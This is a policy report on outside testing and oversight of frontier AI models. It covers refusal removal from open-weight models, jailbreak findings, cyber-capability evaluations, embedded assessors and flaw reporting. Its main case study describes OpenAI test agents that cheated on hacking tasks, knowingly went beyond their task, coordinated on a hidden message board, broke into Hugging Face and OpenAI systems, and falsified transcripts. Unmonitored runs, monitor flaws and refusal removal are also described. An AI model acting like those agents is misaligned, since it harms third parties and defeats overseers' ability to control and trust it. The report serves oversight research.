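| Withdraw the model | Ends access | Stops new downloads from Moonshot, but existing copies still work |

The possible route to running code on K2.6's computers belongs in the middle column, if those computers were Moonshot's, because Moonshot could restrict what the model can do on its servers without changing the weights. But a downloaded K2.6 will keep giving the harmful advice to anyone who has the jailbreak.

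Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that there should be more focus on identifying and prosecuting people who misuse AI. This is much harder when people run a model privately, because nobody keeps records of what they do with all the private copies of K2.6, the way Anthropic did for Fable 5.

Moonshot has more influence over other companies that host K3. Its licence requires companies that offer the model as a service and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement, in which Moonshot could in principle insist on filters. But the licence terms reported so far are commercial, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

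For now, K3's size is probably a bigger obstacle to misuse than its licence. The weights take up 1.5 terabytes, so the groups able to run them are mostly organisations with a lot of computing equipment, although some developers report running them on clusters of consumer graphics cards. The hardware requirement would stop most people acting alone, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group, and anyone might be able to rent access from a careless host.

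### Why refusals can be removed

Refusal training adjusts the parameters that hold what a model has learned, making it less likely to answer certain questions, but it doesn't reliably delete the knowledge needed to answer them. Someone who has the parameters can train the model further and reverse the adjustment. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had removed most refusals from the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) discusses this problem as it relates to terrorist misuse, and notes that developers measure safety privately, by their own standards, and have no obligation to publish the results.

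Developers can try leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that attackers have less to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on filtered data resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing biology. But these models were small, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A capable model with access to a search engine might therefore get around much of the protection.

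An attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so a tester who fails to jailbreak it learns little about its worst uses. It is more useful to measure what the model can do after someone has deliberately made it dangerous, and the developer needs that result before publishing the weights.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made this kind of measurement for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acted as an attacker with OpenAI's own expertise and computing resources. They modified the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with closed and open models on tests of dangerous abilities.

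The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework in both areas. It might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, to review the method. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI adopted 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it replaced an outdated open model in the comparison with a newer one from DeepSeek. This was serious outside criticism, and it came before the release,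 when OpenAI could still act on it. But the reviewers mainly assessed OpenAI's work, which gives less assurance than repeating the whole experiment themselves.

OpenAI's test has two weaknesses as a template for other releases, and both have become more important. First, its result can go out of date while the weights stay available. Attackers in 2027 can apply better training methods and software to a model that OpenAI tested with 2025 methods. Given OpenAI's resources, its estimate is a reasonable upper limit on what most attackers could have done at the time, but a weaker guide to what they can do later.

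The second weakness is that new models are compared with existing open models, so a series of increases in danger, each of which seems minor, can add up to a large one. In 2025 the comparison included models far weaker than K3, which the DeepLearning.AI newsletter now ranks behind only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. A developer could release a much more dangerous model than gpt-oss today and truthfully say that it adds little to what people can already download.

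### Eleven days between K3's launch and its weights

Moonshot's two-step release gave outsiders a chance to test K3 before the weights became public. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after K3 became available on Moonshot's servers and four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. In their tests, K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the best American models, but better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking as of June.

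K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI also used for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, so the institutes judged that it could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. K3 was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and it never gained full control of the target. The most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average.

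The results were preliminary. Because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, the institutes could run only a selection of tests, and they estimated K3's overall hacking ability from the Chrome test alone. The simulated network also had no active defenders. At about the same time, an unaffiliated researcher, Chaofan Shou, reported that 32 copies of K3 working in parallel had found and exploited several flaws in Redis, a widely used database, in less than two hours. Chaos Labs cautioned that nobody had independently reproduced this. If the result holds up, the institutes may have underestimated what K3 can do in a group, because they tested a single agent.

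The comparison with American models also makes K3 look safer than it is. The institutes tested the American models with their filters off to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the filters on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary attacker would therefore choose between a weaker model that helps and a stronger one that often refuses, so the practical gap could be much smaller than 17 steps against 28.5.

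A developer that plans to publish weights can get some of the benefits of testing both before and after release by hosting the model first, because outsiders can find flaws while the developer can still change the model or withhold the weights. Moonshot's eleven-day period was very short for this. Mindgard found its flaw in July but didn't email Moonshot until the period was ending. Moonshot also didn't postpone the weights after AISI and CAISI published their results, perhaps because the institutes had found K3 below the frontier.

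### The case for publishing weights anyway

People who favour open release argue that it improves scrutiny. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, believes that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". People with the weights can examine a model more deeply than most contracted evaluators can, and can publish their findings without approval from the developer's lawyers. They can also repeat a test on the same model years later, whereas a closed model may change or disappear.

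Outsiders began to use this freedom soon after Moonshot published K3's weights. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's servers, where a filter was active, with the official weights on another company's servers, where there was none. An outsider can't make that comparison with a closed model unless the developer agrees to remove the filter. Only the first version reasoned before answering, so the filter may not explain every difference between them. But anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiment with only the filter changed.

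Publishing the weights helps outside testers only if they can use them. A 1.5-terabyte model is too large for the equipment of many university groups, so its size discourages independent research as well as casual misuse. Outsiders could have found the most widely reported flaws in Kimi even if Moonshot had never published the weights. Mindgard's jailbreak used complex instructions, which a tester can try on a hosted model, and AISI and CAISI did their tests before the weights were due.

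Finding a flaw in a downloaded model is also less likely to lead to a repair. If researchers find one in K3, Moonshot can correct it in K4, and other people can publish a safer version of K3. Companies that want a safe product will probably switch to these versions, but the people most likely to misuse K3 have no reason to. Finding flaws therefore improves later models and honest users' copies much more than it reduces deliberate misuse.

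Supporters of open release also argue that only the added risk should count. If a person can get the same dangerous advice from a textbook, another open model or a jailbroken closed one, K2.6 has made little difference. This standard seems fair, and OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. Mindgard's finding can't settle whether Kimi adds risk, because Mindgard did not show that the advice worked or that it was better than what people could find elsewhere. Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used one, GLM-5.2, to analyse an attack on its systems.

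For hacking, at least, AISI has estimated the gap between open and closed models, judging in July 2026 that two leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. This partly supports the argument about added risk, because the best open models can do only what the best closed ones could do months earlier. But a closed model's filters and account checks limit who can use its abilities, and those limits disappear when an open model catches up. If the gap stays the same, then between October 2026 and January 2027 anyone will be able to download a model with abilities like those Anthropic reserved for vetted users of Mythos 5 in June 2026. Defenders would have had only those four to seven months to use the restricted model to find and repair their own weaknesses.

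## The Hugging Face attack, July 2026: harm from models before public release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Unlike Moonshot, which lost control of its Kimi models when it published their weights, OpenAI lost control of models that the public mostly couldn't use.

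### How a hacking test became an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a short code, called a flag, as proof. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with weaker safeguards than its products have. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

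Many of the tasks had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. On July 8 one of these agents began leaving messages on an internal server, where other agents found them.

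OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board by July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and obtained some private data.

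The agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked, and they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would reveal this. They had already worked out the answers, or flags, by a shortcut, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

Agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. A few refused, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical".

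Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of an agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These falsifications were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. This is a problem for any outside evaluator, because transcripts are usually the main evidence of what an agent did.

### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion three days later, when OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. The dates in the table come mostly from OpenAI's account.

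| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the internal server |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the server, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | With the server rebuilt and testing under way again, agents set up a new message board |
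| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI took nine days after the first break-in to identify its own agents as the source. It found them only because they had gone on to attack OpenAI's research network, where they gained administrator access to a group of computers on July 19. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data.

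It had missed earlier chances. Another team had seen signs of the message board about six weeks before the server crash in July, but the managers who handled the crash did not know about the board or its significance. They repaired the server, which happened to wipe the board, and allowed testing to resume.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The activity was conspicuous enough to make this plausible, although such estimates tend to be too favourable because the company already knows what behaviour to look for.

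OpenAI has since required this monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The claim has not yet been tested in court.

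### Which of the models were public

Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published Sol's system card on July 9, so Sol became public after the tests had started and about two days before the attack. OpenAI has since shut down and encrypted the research model, which was about the same size as Sol.

OpenAI had switched off the Sol agents' filters against hacking, which were on in the product that customers got. Wijk and colleagues think these filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. OpenAI later tested how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym tasks, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A user testing Sol after release would therefore have been very unlikely to see this behaviour,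 and users had no way to test the research model.

Testing before release would not have helped much either. A model that a company never plans to release doesn't go through a pre-release evaluation. Outsiders evaluated Sol, and METR was partly confident that OpenAI would catch misbehaviour, but it based that confidence on what OpenAI itself had noticed. METR published its findings on June 26, the day agents first gained administrator access to OpenAI's server. At that point, OpenAI had not understood what was happening in a part of its work that it didn't monitor.

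### METR's argument that testing before release comes too late

In January 2025, 18 months before the attack, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that companies and evaluators were treating AI models like cars or children's toys. Testing such products before sale makes sense because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can also endanger the public while it is still inside the company, in three ways.

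First, someone could steal the model. A thief with the weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and testing before release does little to prevent this. METR pointed out that theft makes training hard to undo. A company can stop internal use or withdraw a public product, but a trained model remains worth stealing as long as the company keeps it.

Second, employees could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Third, the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers the company doesn't control. METR noted that this could happen even during training.

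An evaluation just before release comes too late if any of these happens first. METR still called testing before release "likely a necessary measure" because it can prevent harm by outside users. It also wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before they use a model widely themselves, and to forecast those abilities before training. Its other recommendations were stronger security, monitoring of internal use, more disclosure and better protection for whistleblowers.

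The July attack is strong evidence for the third danger, but not for the other two, since nobody stole the model and no employee directed the attack. It also complicates METR's advice to test earlier, because the agents broke out during the kind of test METR had recommended, one that measures dangerous abilities before a model goes into wide use. AISI's agents also acted against real people and organisations during cyber tests. Earlier testing is useful only if the company can contain and monitor the model during the test, so METR's advice on security and monitoring is at least as important as its advice to test earlier.

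### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried to measure this kind of risk across the industry in early 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast their systems were improving. METR assessed the companies rather than a particular model, and it designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of when companies planned to release models.

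METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard for the company to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

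The July attack came two months after publication and fits the definition only partly. OpenAI had launched the agents and could stop their runs, but for days nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing together. When OpenAI cleared the first message board, agents built another within days. This suggests that a partial fix may not be enough, though it does not prove METR's forecast.

The companies could not veto the report, an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. However, each could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing details mattered greatly to its conclusions about risk.

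METR's need to stay on good terms with companies also affected its decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly support and did not consider very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which makes the report less useful to anyone who wants to know which company has the weakest safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise covering August to October 2026.

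### Six days inside OpenAI

The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered a narrower subject, but the investigators had deeper access. According to The Decoder, METR says outsiders doing such work should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt got about half of this. OpenAI gave them roughly 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made unavailable even to its own researchers. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated the attack.

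The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. On that visit and the next, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much fuller set of 1,196. In total they spent six days there between July 29 and August 16. They could not demand this material, but OpenAI supplied it when they asked, and they believe it greatly strengthened their findings.

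Even so, three people could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments each. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read and summarise them. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol had misled them. Greenblatt wrote that the AI's analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported. The counts of agents and messages are probably roughly correct because they come from a nearly complete record, but the accounts of why agents acted as they did are less reliable.

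OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions without saying so. They also admitted that their concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about the text.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The test was very useful to OpenAI, which received a 61-page report, but outsiders learned little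 from it. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### The agreements of November 16

OpenAI signed agreements with its four embedded assessors two months after Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" on September 12. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

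In an announcement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI offers assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The resources include source code, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. This is far more than most contracted evaluators get before a release, though OpenAI's terms vary by assessor.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
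|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI approves | Two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
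| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

Each assessor can examine less of the company than an employee can see. In its first phase, METR may set its own priorities, but only within one training run, which OpenAI acknowledged is less than METR had proposed in October. A research model from another run, like the one behind the July attack, could fall outside that scope. METR has also tentatively agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring, which is closer to what failed in July.

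Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of an assessor's role. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. On October 1 Apollo Research had argued that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access". Four months is much longer than the week that most evaluators get before a release, but the access is still temporary.

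### What Apollo can learn and publish

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI promised not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, though it may do so for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. According to Apollo's statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the same rule applies to redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from a report, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. This improves on the summer's test of the monitoring system, when evaluators could not disclose redactions independently. But OpenAI decides what counts as a security risk, so outsiders will struggle to check whether it keeps its promise.

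The rules on dealing with OpenAI's staff may matter more. Apollo can suggest names for OpenAI's list of approved employees. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

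These rules would make it hard to find the kind of failure that preceded the July attack. In late May one team saw an agent break its rules, but the people who later dealt with the crash did not hear about it. An assessor would most likely learn of this from a worried employee or from internal messages. The employee would now have to go through OpenAI, and no assessor can read the messages.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

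Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators of the July attack, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Boise State Public Radio reports that he was one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired. He has reason to be angry with the company, but he knows better than most outsiders what an investigator there would need. Von Arx of Nightingale objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak with employees.

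Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and he considered the assessors credible. But he thought they fell short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He also doubted that Goodfire's role was an assessment, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

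OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. The Straits Times noted that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. That is a good reason to restrict copying and to supply company laptops, which OpenAI did over the summer. It is a weaker reason to limit which employees an assessor may question, because an assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement can keep a secret learned in conversation just as well as one read in source code.

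The dispute has continued since the announcement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo could say this publicly because its agreement lets it describe the conditions of its work. Researchers at Nightingale said OpenAI's limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

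TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many safety researchers, including Apollo's, believe outsiders stationed inside OpenAI could have prevented an incident like July's. This is plausible, mainly because an assessor could have asked which tests the monitors covered and learned that ExploitGym was not among them. Assessors would have been less likely to spot the agents by reading transcripts, because the August investigators had so much trouble even though they knew what to look for.

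### Anthropic's arrangement

Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access, which Mowshowitz treats as the standard OpenAI failed to meet. Anthropic had tried something similar earlier in the year, when a staff member initiated an embedded red teaming exercise. METR used the findings in the Frontier Risk Report.

In November, TecnoAndroid described OpenAI as apparently the first company to put the idea into practice, although Anthropic had named Accenture as its assessor two months earlier. Anthropic has therefore promised more than OpenAI but done less to carry out its promise. Apollo has described its terms in enough detail for critics to find gaps in them, and Accenture would need to do the same before anyone could judge whether Anthropic's evaluators have an employee's access.

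## What companies did with outside findings: the Belfer Center's count

If companies ignore what outside testers find, it matters much less whether the testers work before release or after. In a November 2026 study from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School, Stephen Casper and three co-authors searched for public evidence that companies had responded to outside evaluations. For 86% of the findings of significant risk, they found no adequate response on the public record.

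### How the researchers counted

The researchers started with 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning the finding rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published safety frameworks. Of the adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

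The researchers counted a company response only if it was a specific measure in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to describe the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14.0%) had such a response. The researchers also documented uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

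Using the companies' own frameworks makes the count harder for them to dismiss, since they have already agreed that the hazards those frameworks cover matter. But the count probably leaves out many everyday faults. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers dangerous capabilities such as hacking, so a report that GPT-4o flattered its users might not have qualified.

The count also leaves out most of what ordinary users find, because it draws on published evaluation reports. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained, and Anthropic added a filter to Claude Fable 5 after Amazon privately reported a flaw. Both companies acted quickly and explained their changes publicly, but neither case began with a published evaluation report. The 86% therefore measures how companies respond to professional evaluators and is little evidence of how they respond to public outcry.

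### Repairs that nobody announced

A company can repair a flaw without telling anyone, or announce the repair without crediting whoever found the flaw. The researchers' definition excludes both, so the 86% very likely overstates how often companies did nothing. The researchers concluded only that there is "limited public evidence" that developers respond consistently.

The size of the error depends on how often companies give public credit. If companies repaired a share *a* of the significant findings and publicly credited the finding for a share *q* of those repairs, the documented share is *a* × *q*. That share is 25 out of 179, or 14%, so *a* = 14% / *q*.

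| Share of repairs that companies publicly credit | Share of findings they repaired |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

If companies repaired more than half of the findings, they credited fewer than 28% of their repairs. That is quite possible, because companies publish little about safety testing and so are unlikely to publish much about repairs. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that, in an index of 30 AI agents, the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no published data from outside testing.

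Companies can also have legitimate reasons not to act, such as investigating a finding and concluding that it is wrong. A reasoned rebuttal would not meet the researchers' definition of a response. Some of the 179 findings may well have been mistaken. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems become more complex. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the newest findings before the study came out.

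Other errors make companies look better than they should. A company can announce a repair that doesn't work, and the definition doesn't require anyone outside to check it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI claimed to have fixed a problem with the model. OpenAI said its own external red teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly run the tests it needed to verify this, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account, which may have been correct.

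Some findings also never reach the public, because a developer can sometimes withdraw before an assessor publishes, as companies could with METR's Frontier Risk Report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a company can use such a right to keep adverse findings secret, so that the public is told only that a review took place. The Belfer Center researchers could not count findings like these. It is unclear which way this biases the 86%, because a company might keep a finding secret and still fix the flaw.

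*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document what it did about each finding and why, and send this to the assessor and to the body that oversees assessors. The assessor would then retest the model in the settings where people use it and check that the repair hadn't caused new faults. The company and the oversight body would see the full report, including confidential material, while the public would see less. This would at least let someone outside the company confirm a repair without publishing details that might help attackers.

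### Whether the stage of testing made a difference

The study's abstract does not separate significant findings made before release from those made afterwards, so the 86% can't show which stage leads to more repairs.

Even separate figures for testing before and after release could mislead, because companies have different reasons to disclose repairs at each stage. Before release, a company can fix a flaw that no customer has seen, and confidentiality terms may stop the evaluator from mentioning it. After release, a company has more reason to announce a repair, because customers and regulators may already know about the flaw. If companies repaired 60% of flaws found before release but credited outside testers for only a fifth of those repairs, the documented rate would be 12%. If they repaired 30% of flaws found after release and credited testers for three-fifths of those repairs, it would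 be 18%. Post-release testing would then look more effective even though it led to repairs half as often.

The count weakens any assumption that developers routinely fix the problems professional evaluators find. Evaluators who publish reports usually have reputations, contacts at the developer and time to argue their case. An unaffiliated tester often has none of these, and faces several obstacles before a developer even reads the report.

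### Terms of service and legal risk

Testing a released model may breach its terms of service. In 2024, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported that the leading companies' terms prohibited outside research on safety and trustworthiness, so researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. Company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

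People who test ordinary software have more protection than people who test AI models. Many software companies promise not to take legal action against them, the industry has long-standing customs for disclosing flaws, and the US Department of Justice has safeguards for good-faith research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a similar "safe harbor".

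Musk's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate shows that outside researchers face a real legal threat. Banning a tester's account can stop research just as effectively, because without access the tester can't reproduce a flaw or check whether the developer has fixed it.

These rules deter researchers more than criminals, because a university researcher with a named account and an employer has a lot to lose, while someone planning a crime has little reason to care about terms of service. But developers reasonably worry that if they exempted anyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would claim it too, and a researcher probing a model for help with weapons sends much the same messages as a criminal would. A workable safe harbour would therefore need conditions that a criminal is unlikely to meet, such as prompt reporting and limits on how far a tester goes after finding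 a flaw. It would also need to protect testers from both lawsuits and account bans, since a promise not to sue is little use to someone who has lost access.

### Where a report goes

A tester who accepts these risks still has to get the report to someone who can act on it. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use for a particular flaw. Some had resorted to posting jailbreaks on social media, where anyone could copy them.

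The twelve systems collected very different information. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, which matters to anyone who has broken a company's terms to find a flaw. Even the longer forms often left out information a developer needs to fix a flaw. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and customers use it through Anthropic's website and other companies' products, but most forms collected only the model's name.

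Many flaws affect several companies' models. In Gray Swan's contests, for example, attacks also worked on newer models that the contestants had never seen. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so whoever finds a flaw has to contact every affected company, often through a different form each time. If they tell only one developer, that developer may protect its own customers while the attack still works on other companies' models.

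Too many reports can also be a problem. Security researchers warned that many people might submit the same flaw with slightly different prompts and overwhelm whoever has to read the reports. This makes a large crowd of testers less useful, because a developer that receives thousands of near-duplicates may take longer to notice a new and serious flaw among them.

### What FLARE-AI built and tested

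FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, replaces many forms with one. Users first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but an expert can fill in up to 30.

The system then suggests where to send the report. The tester can choose from dozens of developers, government agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI sends the same machine-readable report to each recipient chosen. It does not store reports centrally, partly because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Several of the organisations the researchers worked with have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI.

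FLARE-AI blocks normal submission of reports about sexual images of children and directs whoever is reporting to specialist authorities. Few of the twelve existing systems gave any guidance on such reports. Someone who had found the fault in Grok's image editing could easily have broken the law by attaching an example to a report.

The evidence that FLARE-AI works is limited so far. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They got stuck on ambiguous terms and on questions they couldn't answer because the form had no "unknown" option, and the team fixed these problems. This is a reasonable test of whether people can fill in the form, but it doesn't show whether more people will report flaws or whether developers will fix them faster. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research.

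A better form also can't make a developer answer. Mindgard knew to contact Moonshot about Kimi, but says its messages went unanswered for weeks. Sending the report to a coordinator such as CERT would at least have told someone else about the flaw and given Moonshot a reason to reply. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found outside disclosure greatly sped up companies' repairs to ordinary software. AI models are harder to repair this way because they don't give the same answer every time, so a tester may struggle to tell whether a flaw has gone or just become rarer. Developers can also change a closed model without announcing it, so a flaw might disappear before anyone else can confirm it existed.

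### Rewards and who offers protection

Several large developers pay for some reports. The table includes the programmes that Longpre and colleagues list and the one Anthropic opened after Fable 5 returned. Developers can change the terms of these programmes at any time.

| Developer | Programme | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Rewards for AI flaws since 2023 | Security and privacy attacks, with harmful content going through separate channels |
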